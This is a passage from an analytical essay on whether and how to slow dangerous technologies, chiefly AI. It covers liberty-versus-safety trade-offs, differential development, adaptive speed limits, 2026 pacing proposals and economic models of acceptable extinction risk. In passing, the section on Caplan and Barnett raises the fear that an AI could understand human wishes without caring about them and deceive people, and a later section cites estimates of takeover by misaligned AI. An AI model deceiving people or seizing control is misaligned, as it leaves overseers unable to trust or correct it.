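Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, defended trading some liberty for safety in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *Posner’s Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review in Mises Daily, quotes him as calling civil liberties "the point of balance between security and liberty, with neither entitled to priority". On this view, the balance should shift towards security as the danger grows. According to the review, Posner suggests that people might have to accept comprehensive surveillance, and he would not rule out torture or punishing terrorists' families.

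The reviewer replies that governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold would kill about seven times as many, though from a larger population.

To strike a balance, Posner needs some way of weighing both sides. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, examines Posner's method, which divides what society spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. For an asteroid two kilometres wide, it was about 1 in 800 million, while the estimated probability was 1 in 250,000, so Posner reasonably concluded that governments should spend more. But Parson found the method of little help with a particle accelerator that had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. The only evident way to lower that risk was to restrict the research. The estimates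 were flexible enough to support either restricting it or allowing it, and civil liberties are at least as hard to price.

The powers Bostrom has in mind could be misused even though they are meant to be narrow, because equipment able to detect a secret pathogen laboratory can also detect a secret political meeting. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a precedent from a democracy. The United States classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong versions from civilians, partly to preserve its own ability to spy. Whether institutions can prevent such misuse is a separate question.

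The best reply is that a catastrophe would destroy liberty too. The people it killed would lose all their freedom, and frightened survivors might accept far harsher controls than anyone would propose today, as they do in Bostrom's story of easily made atomic bombs. Strict rules adopted early might therefore leave people freer than no rules followed by a disaster. Still, survivors of most disasters would live under many governments, some of which would probably relax their controls, while under a world tyranny there would be no other government to do so.

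Caplan accepts a small chance of totalitarianism as the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, and Matthew Barnett would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. But both doubt that the danger is so clear. Caplan thinks that moderation and inaction are underrated, because few problems that people once considered intolerable turned out to be so. Barnett found the case for an AI catastrophe too abstract, and was encouraged by how well GPT-4, a chatbot from 2023, seemed to understand human morality. However, a system can understand what people want without caring about it, so this does little to answer the fear that AI will deceive people.

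### How likely, how long and how bad

People who agree about the dangers of both disaster and tyranny can still disagree about control, as an invented example shows. Suppose a world authority lowers the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a global tyranny by 2 points. The population stays at or soon returns to 8.2 billion. Each person who dies in the disaster loses 40 years of life, and each year of life under tyranny is worth a quarter less. If humanity avoids extinction, it lasts another 10,000 years.

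| Disaster prevented | Length of tyranny | Expected years of life saved | Equivalent years lost to tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of 15% of humanity | 50 years | 2.5 billion | 2 billion |
| Death of 15% of humanity | 1,000 years | 2.5 billion | 41 billion |
| Extinction | 1,000 years | 4.1 trillion | 41 billion |
| Extinction | 10,000 years | 4.1 trillion | 410 billion |

The authority does more good than harm against a disaster that kills 15% of humanity only if the tyranny would last less than about 60 years. Against extinction, it does more good than harm even if the tyranny lasts as long as humanity does. These comparisons include future people. On the person-affecting view, the later centuries of a tyranny would not count, so control would look better against the smaller disaster.

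The result also changes if tyranny is more likely or worse than assumed. If Caplan's 25% replaces the 2 percentage points, the expected loss from a 10,000-year tyranny would be 5.1 trillion years, more than the authority saved by preventing extinction. Caplan also suspects that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case assuming that tyranny removes a quarter of life's value greatly understates the harm. But his 25% applies to a world with only one country. The risk under a treaty that left today's countries independent would be closer to his 0.1%, which would reduce the expected loss from a 10,000-year tyranny to about 20 billion years.

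## The case for limiting speed and direction

People who fear both disasters and a world authority often propose to regulate how fast a dangerous technology develops and which other technologies come first. They expect to keep most of the benefits of progress, though somewhat later. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) applies this argument to AI, saying that even if companies stopped improving their most advanced systems today, existing ones would support years of innovation and growth as businesses built data centres and learned to use the systems. That is a good reason not to worry much about a pause of a year or two, but a long pause would still delay any cure that only a better system could find.

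### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom gave the name "differential technological development" to the principle of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, especially those that guard against other technologies. He suspects that if people keep inventing, they will eventually discover almost every important technology that is possible. Governments would then have more influence over the order of discoveries than over which ones are eventually made.

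Suppose that cheap tools for engineering pathogens arrive in 2040 and add 0.5% a year to the risk of a global catastrophe, until very fast vaccines remove the danger in 2060. The total risk is about 9.5%. If governments delay the tools by ten years and bring the vaccines forward by five, the dangerous period shrinks from 20 years to five and the risk falls to about 2.5%. The world loses ten years of one technology, which is a much smaller loss than ten years of all progress.

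In practice, it is hard to tell which research is protective. Virologists who want a vaccine against future strains have to study how viruses escape immunity, and the same knowledge would help someone design a strain that escapes it. AI can speed up work on both vaccines and dangerous strains. Companies also have an incentive to describe whatever they are doing as safety research.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers a partial solution. It would require AI companies to use perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. Auditors would check that the work was public, without having to judge whether it was really about safety. A company that used this share to make its systems more capable would bear the whole burden and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out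 of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. Some of the work would also make AI more capable. In its modelling, the group assumes that the 25% would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power used for them directly.

Slowing a dangerous technology also requires more international agreement than speeding up a protective one, because countries that don't slow down can still develop the dangerous technology. A single government can start funding better vaccines immediately, without waiting for others to agree, and the whole world benefits.

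### Protection that does not centralise power

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, builds on the half of the principle that people can act on without anyone's permission. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he calls his approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

Buterin favours technologies that protect people without giving anyone more power over them. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps make an epidemic less likely, whoever started it, without tracking anyone's movements. Software that programmers have mathematically proved correct is harder to attack. A worldwide network of cameras might also stop attacks, but it would fail his test because whoever ran it would gain power over everyone else. He also thinks societies tend to be freer where defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains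 made it hard to conquer and whose government is unusually local. One country is weak evidence, though the mechanism is plausible.

The weakness of d/acc is that some dangers may have no good defence. Filters would help against an engineered virus, but nobody knows of an equivalent defence against a superintelligence. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepts that powerful AI may arrive before the defences do. If making companies liable for harm proved too weak, he would prepare a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. One permission would cover every chip, so officials could not switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running.

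This design deals well with selective abuse. But the three bodies could together shut down the whole world's AI industry, which is a lot of central power under a philosophy meant to avoid it.

### Learning before it is too late

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology whose harms are uncertain. In their model, industries can switch to a new technology that is more productive than the old one but may turn out to cause a disaster. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that the technology is safe. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched can't switch back. The best course in the model is to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

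The case for delaying a technology is stronger if people couldn't abandon it later. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 1 unit a year for 30 years and a 10% chance of being harmful, and waiting a year would reveal which. Waiting would lose 0.9 units of benefit on average. If people could drop a harmful technology after a year, waiting would be worthwhile only if the technology would do more than 9 units of damage in that year. If they were stuck with it for all 30 years, waiting would be worthwhile if the damage exceeded 0.3 units a year.

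Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to how productive the technology is, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Rapid improvement may therefore be a reason to hold a technology back, though critics of regulation usually cite it as a reason not to. Companies that don't bear all the damage will adopt the technology too quickly. A uniform tax across industries helps, but it generally can't produce the best result.

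In this model people learn about a technology simply because time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by doing, in which people learn about a technology by using more of it. A rare side effect of a new drug shows up only after many patients have taken it, and a slow one only after years. Some harms appear only after wide use over a long time. Learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

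Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator facing a company that knows at least as much as the regulator does and is keener on the technology than society is, because it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gain. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how keen it is. The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own evidence. The company may expand the technology up to that limit without penalty but no further, and the regulator revises the limit as evidence comes in.

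The rule works because the regulator can learn more from the company's caution than from its enthusiasm. If a company that is keener than society to move fast still stays below the limit, society would want it to stay there too. If it wants to exceed the limit, it may have private evidence of safety, or it may not care enough about the harm, and the regulator can't tell which. The speed limit guarantees that society does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself. No other rule can guarantee more, since the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't.

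A regulator is also likely to stick to this rule. Under other rules with the same guarantee, such as some that combine a limit with payments, the regulator would eventually have reason to change the terms, and the company might act strategically to influence the change. This matters because companies put a lot of effort into persuading governments to reconsider.

The result concerns the form of the rule and does not determine how high the limit should be. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit and that no rival can avoid it. Learning by doing would be worthless if a technology could cause an existential catastrophe the first time someone built it, because no one would survive to use what was learned.

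### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

A government that slows AI down will want to limit both the danger and the delay, because a rival could take the lead if the delay is too long. Gan works out when a government can promise both limits. In his scenario, companies at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each stage along the way may come at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, and the danger may be at most about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

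The government can keep both promises only if safety research reduces the danger fast enough. Without any protection, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. They have 30 months. In Gan's central case, if researchers get all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2 months. If their work is less than 57% as productive as that case assumes, they can't finish in time under any plan, and the government has to give up one of its promises.

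Under Gan's two-stage plan, the company does safety research first and then follows its original development schedule, up to a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year, so after a year's wait the company needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep to that schedule, instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. The plan keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the central case. Between 57% and 69%, nobody knows whether another plan would work.

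| | Full speed | Plan that works even if safety research is only 69% as productive | Cheapest plan if safety research is as productive as assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of safety research only | 0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| Services lost over five years | none | 13% | 4.1% |
| Services lost over two years | none | all | about half |

The risk is 8% under both plans because each includes only enough safety research to meet the ceiling. Customers lose far less in the last column because the company can start serving them again sooner. Better evidence about safety research would therefore save a lot of money, even if the research itself didn't change.

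The 75%, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay are all judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group also guessed that a good system of risk limits would reduce the danger to about 40%, and Gan derived the productivity of safety research from that guess. He notes that other estimates of the danger are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. If the risk started at 10%, customers would give up their services for a much smaller reduction in risk.

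The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's systems will still apply to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than in the central case.

The monthly ceiling offers little protection by itself. If the three companies together stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk under Gan's plan is 8% only because the danger stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would more closely match what people care about.

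Supporters of slowing down also disagree about when to do it. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and smarter systems can help with safety research. Bostrom's timing model favours a late pause for a similar reason. In Gan's central case, a pause does most good at the very start, because the knowledge gained then protects every later step and the early systems are not yet very dangerous to live with. A late start is clearly better only if safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves and half of any early knowledge would be lost. A 12-month pause should then begin in the tenth month, but choosing that date lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%, so on these numbers the date matters much less than pausing at all.

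### Pacing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counted more than 1,300 signatories.

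The AI Futures Project responded in August with four options:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their best systems and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
- Companies may use a system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago.
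- Outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

The group considers the risk limit the best of these if a government runs it well. It would reward companies for choosing safer designs, whereas a limit on computing power only slows them down. But risk estimates are subjective, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are cruder but harder to abuse. The group also admits that 1% a month is far higher than aviation allows, where American regulators accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

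In Gan's model, the cruder rules raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. A rule like the one on shares raises it by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous system. A rule that makes companies do research with older systems raises it by 16.8 points.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). The heads of several rival companies agreed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that both Donald Trump and Beijing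 rejected the call to slow down.

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training or using advanced models, pass independent tests, admit outside evaluators and meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The proposal might also make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called six weeks "substantial" in a business where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

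The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its researchers have continued with smaller experiments, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes. Nothing obliged other companies to wait. Anthropic did move dozens of engineers to safety and security, which may matter more than the dates. Outsiders can't check those dates, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) complains that Anthropic is the only source for both the original plan and the delay. The blog still accepts that something did change, because the company had also disclosed a delay in its share-offering documents, where a false statement would be a legal risk.

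The proposed law would do more, but perhaps not enough. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the waiting period's effect. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, compared with Amodei's target of a year or two. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would delay it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

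Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that even a year or two would be too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States should stop AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause that included every country. The request is fair, because trying to negotiate a pause makes sense only if the pause would be desirable.

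Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down exceed the costs, especially if governments regulate badly or the rules end up favouring a few companies. They would prepare now but act only if automated research passed a danger threshold that governments had set in advance. Companies would then have to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This is a conditional form of differential technological development, and it has few downsides if the danger never appears.

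### When rivals cancel a pause

If only one company pauses, the benefit lasts only until a competitor catches up. A national law can solve this problem within a country, but not between countries.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American ones. They train their systems on the output of American models, a technique called distillation, and adopt methods that others have already paid to test.

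ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, even though leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation probably accounts for most of the difference. It compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who can catch up quite easily if the leader slows down but then finds it harder to go on without someone to follow.

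So a country can slow down without losing its lead if the slowdown lasts less than about a year and its rivals really are followers. If American companies raced ahead with poor security, China could steal the results almost at once, so a slower pace with better protection might lengthen the lead. A government that watched its rivals closely could also end the slowdown when they came near. However, these estimates of the lead are rough, and a government that relied on the full year could easily slow down for too long.

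A delay of several years therefore requires other countries to join. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could delay development by years and perhaps decades. The moderate position then has the same problem as a worldwide ban on superintelligence, because a country that refuses to join can undo the work of those that do.

### Stored-up computing power

A pause can also fail after it ends. Companies and chip factories keep adding computing power during the pause, so progress may leap forward afterwards. Bostrom listed this as one way a pause could backfire, and the AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder". Making companies use all their chips for customers doesn't remove the problem, because they can switch the chips back to research the day the pause ends. Engineers would also keep finding ways to run AI more efficiently.

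In a scenario Gan models, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If a company paused for 12 months at the start and then returned to its usual allocation, it would reach the final stage only about five months late.

Such a pause might still be useful. Gan finds that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learned anything about safety during it, because the company would spend the extra year with a fairly safe early system and then pass through the dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that began after about the thirteenth month would raise the risk instead, because the world would spend the year with a system that was already dangerous. Gan also assumes that taking a step twice as fast makes it no more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the possibility that rushed steps are riskier.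 If they are, the sprint after a pause could undo the benefit or even raise the overall risk.

The surest way to prevent a sprint after the pause is to keep limiting speed. In Gan's two-stage plan, the company resumes development with a much smaller share of its computing power, so every stage stays delayed by the same amount and the extra chips go to safety research. An adaptive speed limit would have a similar effect, because it has no end date on which everyone starts racing again. For international agreements, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", so that countries would not be left with huge stocks of chips if the deal collapsed.

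Temporary regulation would therefore last longer than its name suggests. After a one-year pause, inspectors would still have to check how companies used their chips for as long as development remained dangerous. That would be another 18 months in Gan's scenario, but many years if Lifland is right about how long safety research will take.

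## How much risk greater wealth and longer life are worth

Slowing progress for years isn't worthwhile if it removes less risk than people would reasonably take to become richer and live longer. To estimate how much risk that is, economists start with the small risks people already accept in return for money.

### From a small chance of death to a sum of money

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by looking at what they buy and which jobs they take. The United States Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of roughly $7 million to $16.5 million.

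If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). This calculation becomes less reliable as the risk grows, because it is based on what people's choices show they would pay to avoid very small risks. Hardly anyone could pay the $1 million it gives for a 10% risk.

### When to stop a profitable danger

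Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how many years people should run the AI before switching it off. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

After *T* years, consumption per person has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk. To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected well-being is then proportional to

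e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consumption *c*. Running the AI a little longer adds growth worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a chance *δ* of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. People should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, which happens when

*u*(*c*) ÷ [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* ÷ *δ*.

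The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, so a life worth $10 million is worth $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another rise in income, so they should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

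How soon they get there depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, *γ*. A person with a coefficient of 1 would toss a coin to either double their consumption or lose up to half of it, while someone with a coefficient of 2 would risk losing at most a third.

If *γ* is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, and so does the value of a year of life. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, the logarithm must rise by 4, which means consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

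If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption is set at 1, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%. In that case, people should run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk. If *γ* is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the rule is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whichever of these coefficients they have. They should switch it on only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. At 1.5%, someone with logarithmic utility should accept a total risk of about 10%, compared with 33% at a yearly risk of 1%. Nobody can measure the danger of a future technology to within half a percentage point a year, so a regulator could not use this model to decide even if everyone agreed on the coefficient.

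### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Jones's fuller model compares a world that uses the AI with one that keeps growing at 2% a year without it. In this model, the whole risk of extinction comes when people switch the AI on. Jones calculates the highest risk at which using it would still raise expected well-being.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite wealth, mortality halved |
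|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The low figures for infinite wealth follow from a ceiling on well-being, which exists whenever the coefficient is above 1. With a coefficient of 2, an average American's well-being is 6 on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. If the alternative were permanent stagnation, people should accept a risk of up to one in seven to get infinite wealth. But after Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would bring them half of the benefit anyway, so the limit falls to one in fourteen.

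With a coefficient of 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones calls this result "unappealing". It is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility when the possible gain in wealth is enormous, but a weaker one when the gain is only large.

Longer life changes the answer far more than money does. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These extra years are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because people would be exchanging one chance of dying for another, and the ceiling on well-being doesn't shrink the gain. With a coefficient of 2, the fall in mortality would justify a risk of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%, and faster growth adds only 3 percentage points. (Bostrom's 97% limit is higher mainly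 because he assumes a life of 1,400 years and doesn't discount it.)

The case for accepting danger depends mostly on medical advances that people could not get more safely. If doctors halved the death rate without the AI, the acceptable risk in Jones's model would fall back to about 4%.

If people in the model discount the future less, they have more to lose from extinction, and the acceptable risk for infinite wealth drops from 7.1% to 3.1% at a coefficient of 2. But if the AI also halves mortality, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. At the lower discount rate, halving mortality makes the future worth about eleven times as much, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the population grows as fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

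The 91% figure is a poor guide to policy because the model includes only one chance to lower mortality and no option to wait until the technology is safer. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety work can still reduce the danger. His limits apply to a choice between using a technology now and never using it, so they give little reason to oppose a temporary halt.

### Rich and poor

People with less money have more to gain from growth and, in Jones's model, place a lower value on their own lives. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption instead of 6. If the AI carries a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American should refuse to run it at all, but the poorer person should want to run it for more than five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction.

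Most people in the world are poorer than that, so a worldwide ban based on American values would be stricter than most people have reason to want, provided that the new wealth reached them. If the wealth went mainly to the owners of AI companies, poor people would face the same danger as everyone else and gain little.

### What it is worth paying for safety

A government can also let the technology go ahead and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output as people cut back economic activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, or 35% of a year's output, so losing 4% would have been worthwhile if it removed about a ninth of that risk. Jones doesn't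 claim that 4% was the right amount, but he points out that many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade as Covid was.

The best share of income to spend, *s*, depends on three factors:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of output.

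In Jones's full model, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. The figure falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if the country counts one future generation as large as the present population. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the average is 8.1%, although in a third of them the best choice is to spend nothing.

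Spending 15.8% of output fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Ten years of such spending would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a benefit worth only $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The equations measure the value of life in years of consumption but count only one year of the ten-year sacrifice. If all ten years are counted and Jones's other assumptions are kept, the best response to a 1% risk is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and the best share of output is 8.3% at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk.

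The same correction reduces the rough estimate of 1.8% to 0.18% a year over a decade, or about $50 billion a year for the United States. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has surely risen since then, but it would have to be a thousand times the 2020 figure to reach $50 billion. Jones may therefore be right that the world spends too little, but his model supports very large sums only if the danger is several times greater than his baseline.

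### Cheap precautions and expensive ones

Shulman and Thornley, who proposed spending $400 billion on preventing catastrophes, reach a similar conclusion from much more optimistic assumptions about what money can do. They count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They estimate that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together give an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster over a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

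Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower the probability of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $510 billion of that goes to people already alive. The programme passes the test even if only this benefit is counted, but it would then fail if it achieved less than about four-fifths of the expected reduction in risk.

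In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American output, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At Shulman and Thornley's rate, $1 trillion would do that. This nearly 30-fold difference matters more than anything either side assumes about the value of life. Neither figure comes from a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs with a modest-sounding appeal to intuition, asking readers to imagine many versions of the world and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

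Shulman and Thornley also expect the returns from precautions to diminish quickly, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point. But if wastewater monitoring had already halved the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe, the same research would cut the risk by only a quarter of a point.

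For this reason, their argument supports vaccines, protective equipment and research into AI safety much better than it supports strict global regulation. They warn that a policy that treats future generations as overwhelmingly important could justify extreme burdens on the living, including very cautious rules that delay cures for diseases. They think voters in a democracy would reject such a policy. A cost-benefit test limits the sacrifice to roughly what people would pay for their own safety.

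### A hundredfold disagreement

Growiec and Prettner set a far stricter limit than Jones does. They consider an AI that takes over economic and political decisions and raises growth to 30% a year. In their baseline, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner acting for humanity should refuse the AI if the chance of immediate extinction is above 0.28%. At a coefficient of 2, the limit falls to about one in 87,000, but with logarithmic utility it rises to 45%.

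Most of the gap between these limits and Jones's comes from the value of life. In Growiec and Prettner's equations, well-being is zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, the minimum would be about a dollar a year, which is too little to live on. At a coefficient of 1.5, that ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at the consumption level Jones uses, which is more than American agencies use for a whole life.

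If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the limit in Growiec and Prettner's baseline rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Someone who finds 0.28% more sensible needs another reason for it, such as a belief that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption people should give up to remove the danger completely. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because consumption is growing at 30% a year, giving up seven-eighths of it sets people back by only about seven years, though the first of those years would be miserable. The 87.5% figure is the most that complete safety would be worth, and no one can offer complete safety.

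They also question the risk-aversion coefficient. Evolution may have made people more averse to a danger that strikes everyone together than to the same danger spread across individuals. But a few heads of AI companies may make the decision, and their past success suggests they are unusually willing to take risks. A coefficient estimated from ordinary people's choices may therefore misstate both how much risk humanity would accept and how much these executives will take.

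### What the sums leave out

All these estimates include consumption and survival but leave out liberty. The omission can decide the result because Jones's limits are so sensitive to small changes in the quality of life. In his case with a coefficient of 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk is 4.9%. If enforcing a permanent ban on the AI made life 5% worse for everyone, through surveillance or the loss of free inquiry, the acceptable risk of using the AI would nearly double, to 9.6%. If the AI instead let a few people dominate the rest, and that made life 5% worse, no risk would be acceptable.

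Spending on safety also carries political risk, because governments may give the money to well-connected companies or to safety research that mainly makes AI more capable. Jones also models the danger as separate from wealth, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth helps to pay for safety.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's formula, also gives no extra weight to extinction, so a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the first worse, which could lower the acceptable risk. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that going from near-extinction to extinction would be a greater loss than going from peace to near-extinction, but he expected most people to disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes a preliminary study in which most people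 judged extinction to be very bad and thought governments should invest in preventing it.

### What people say they would accept

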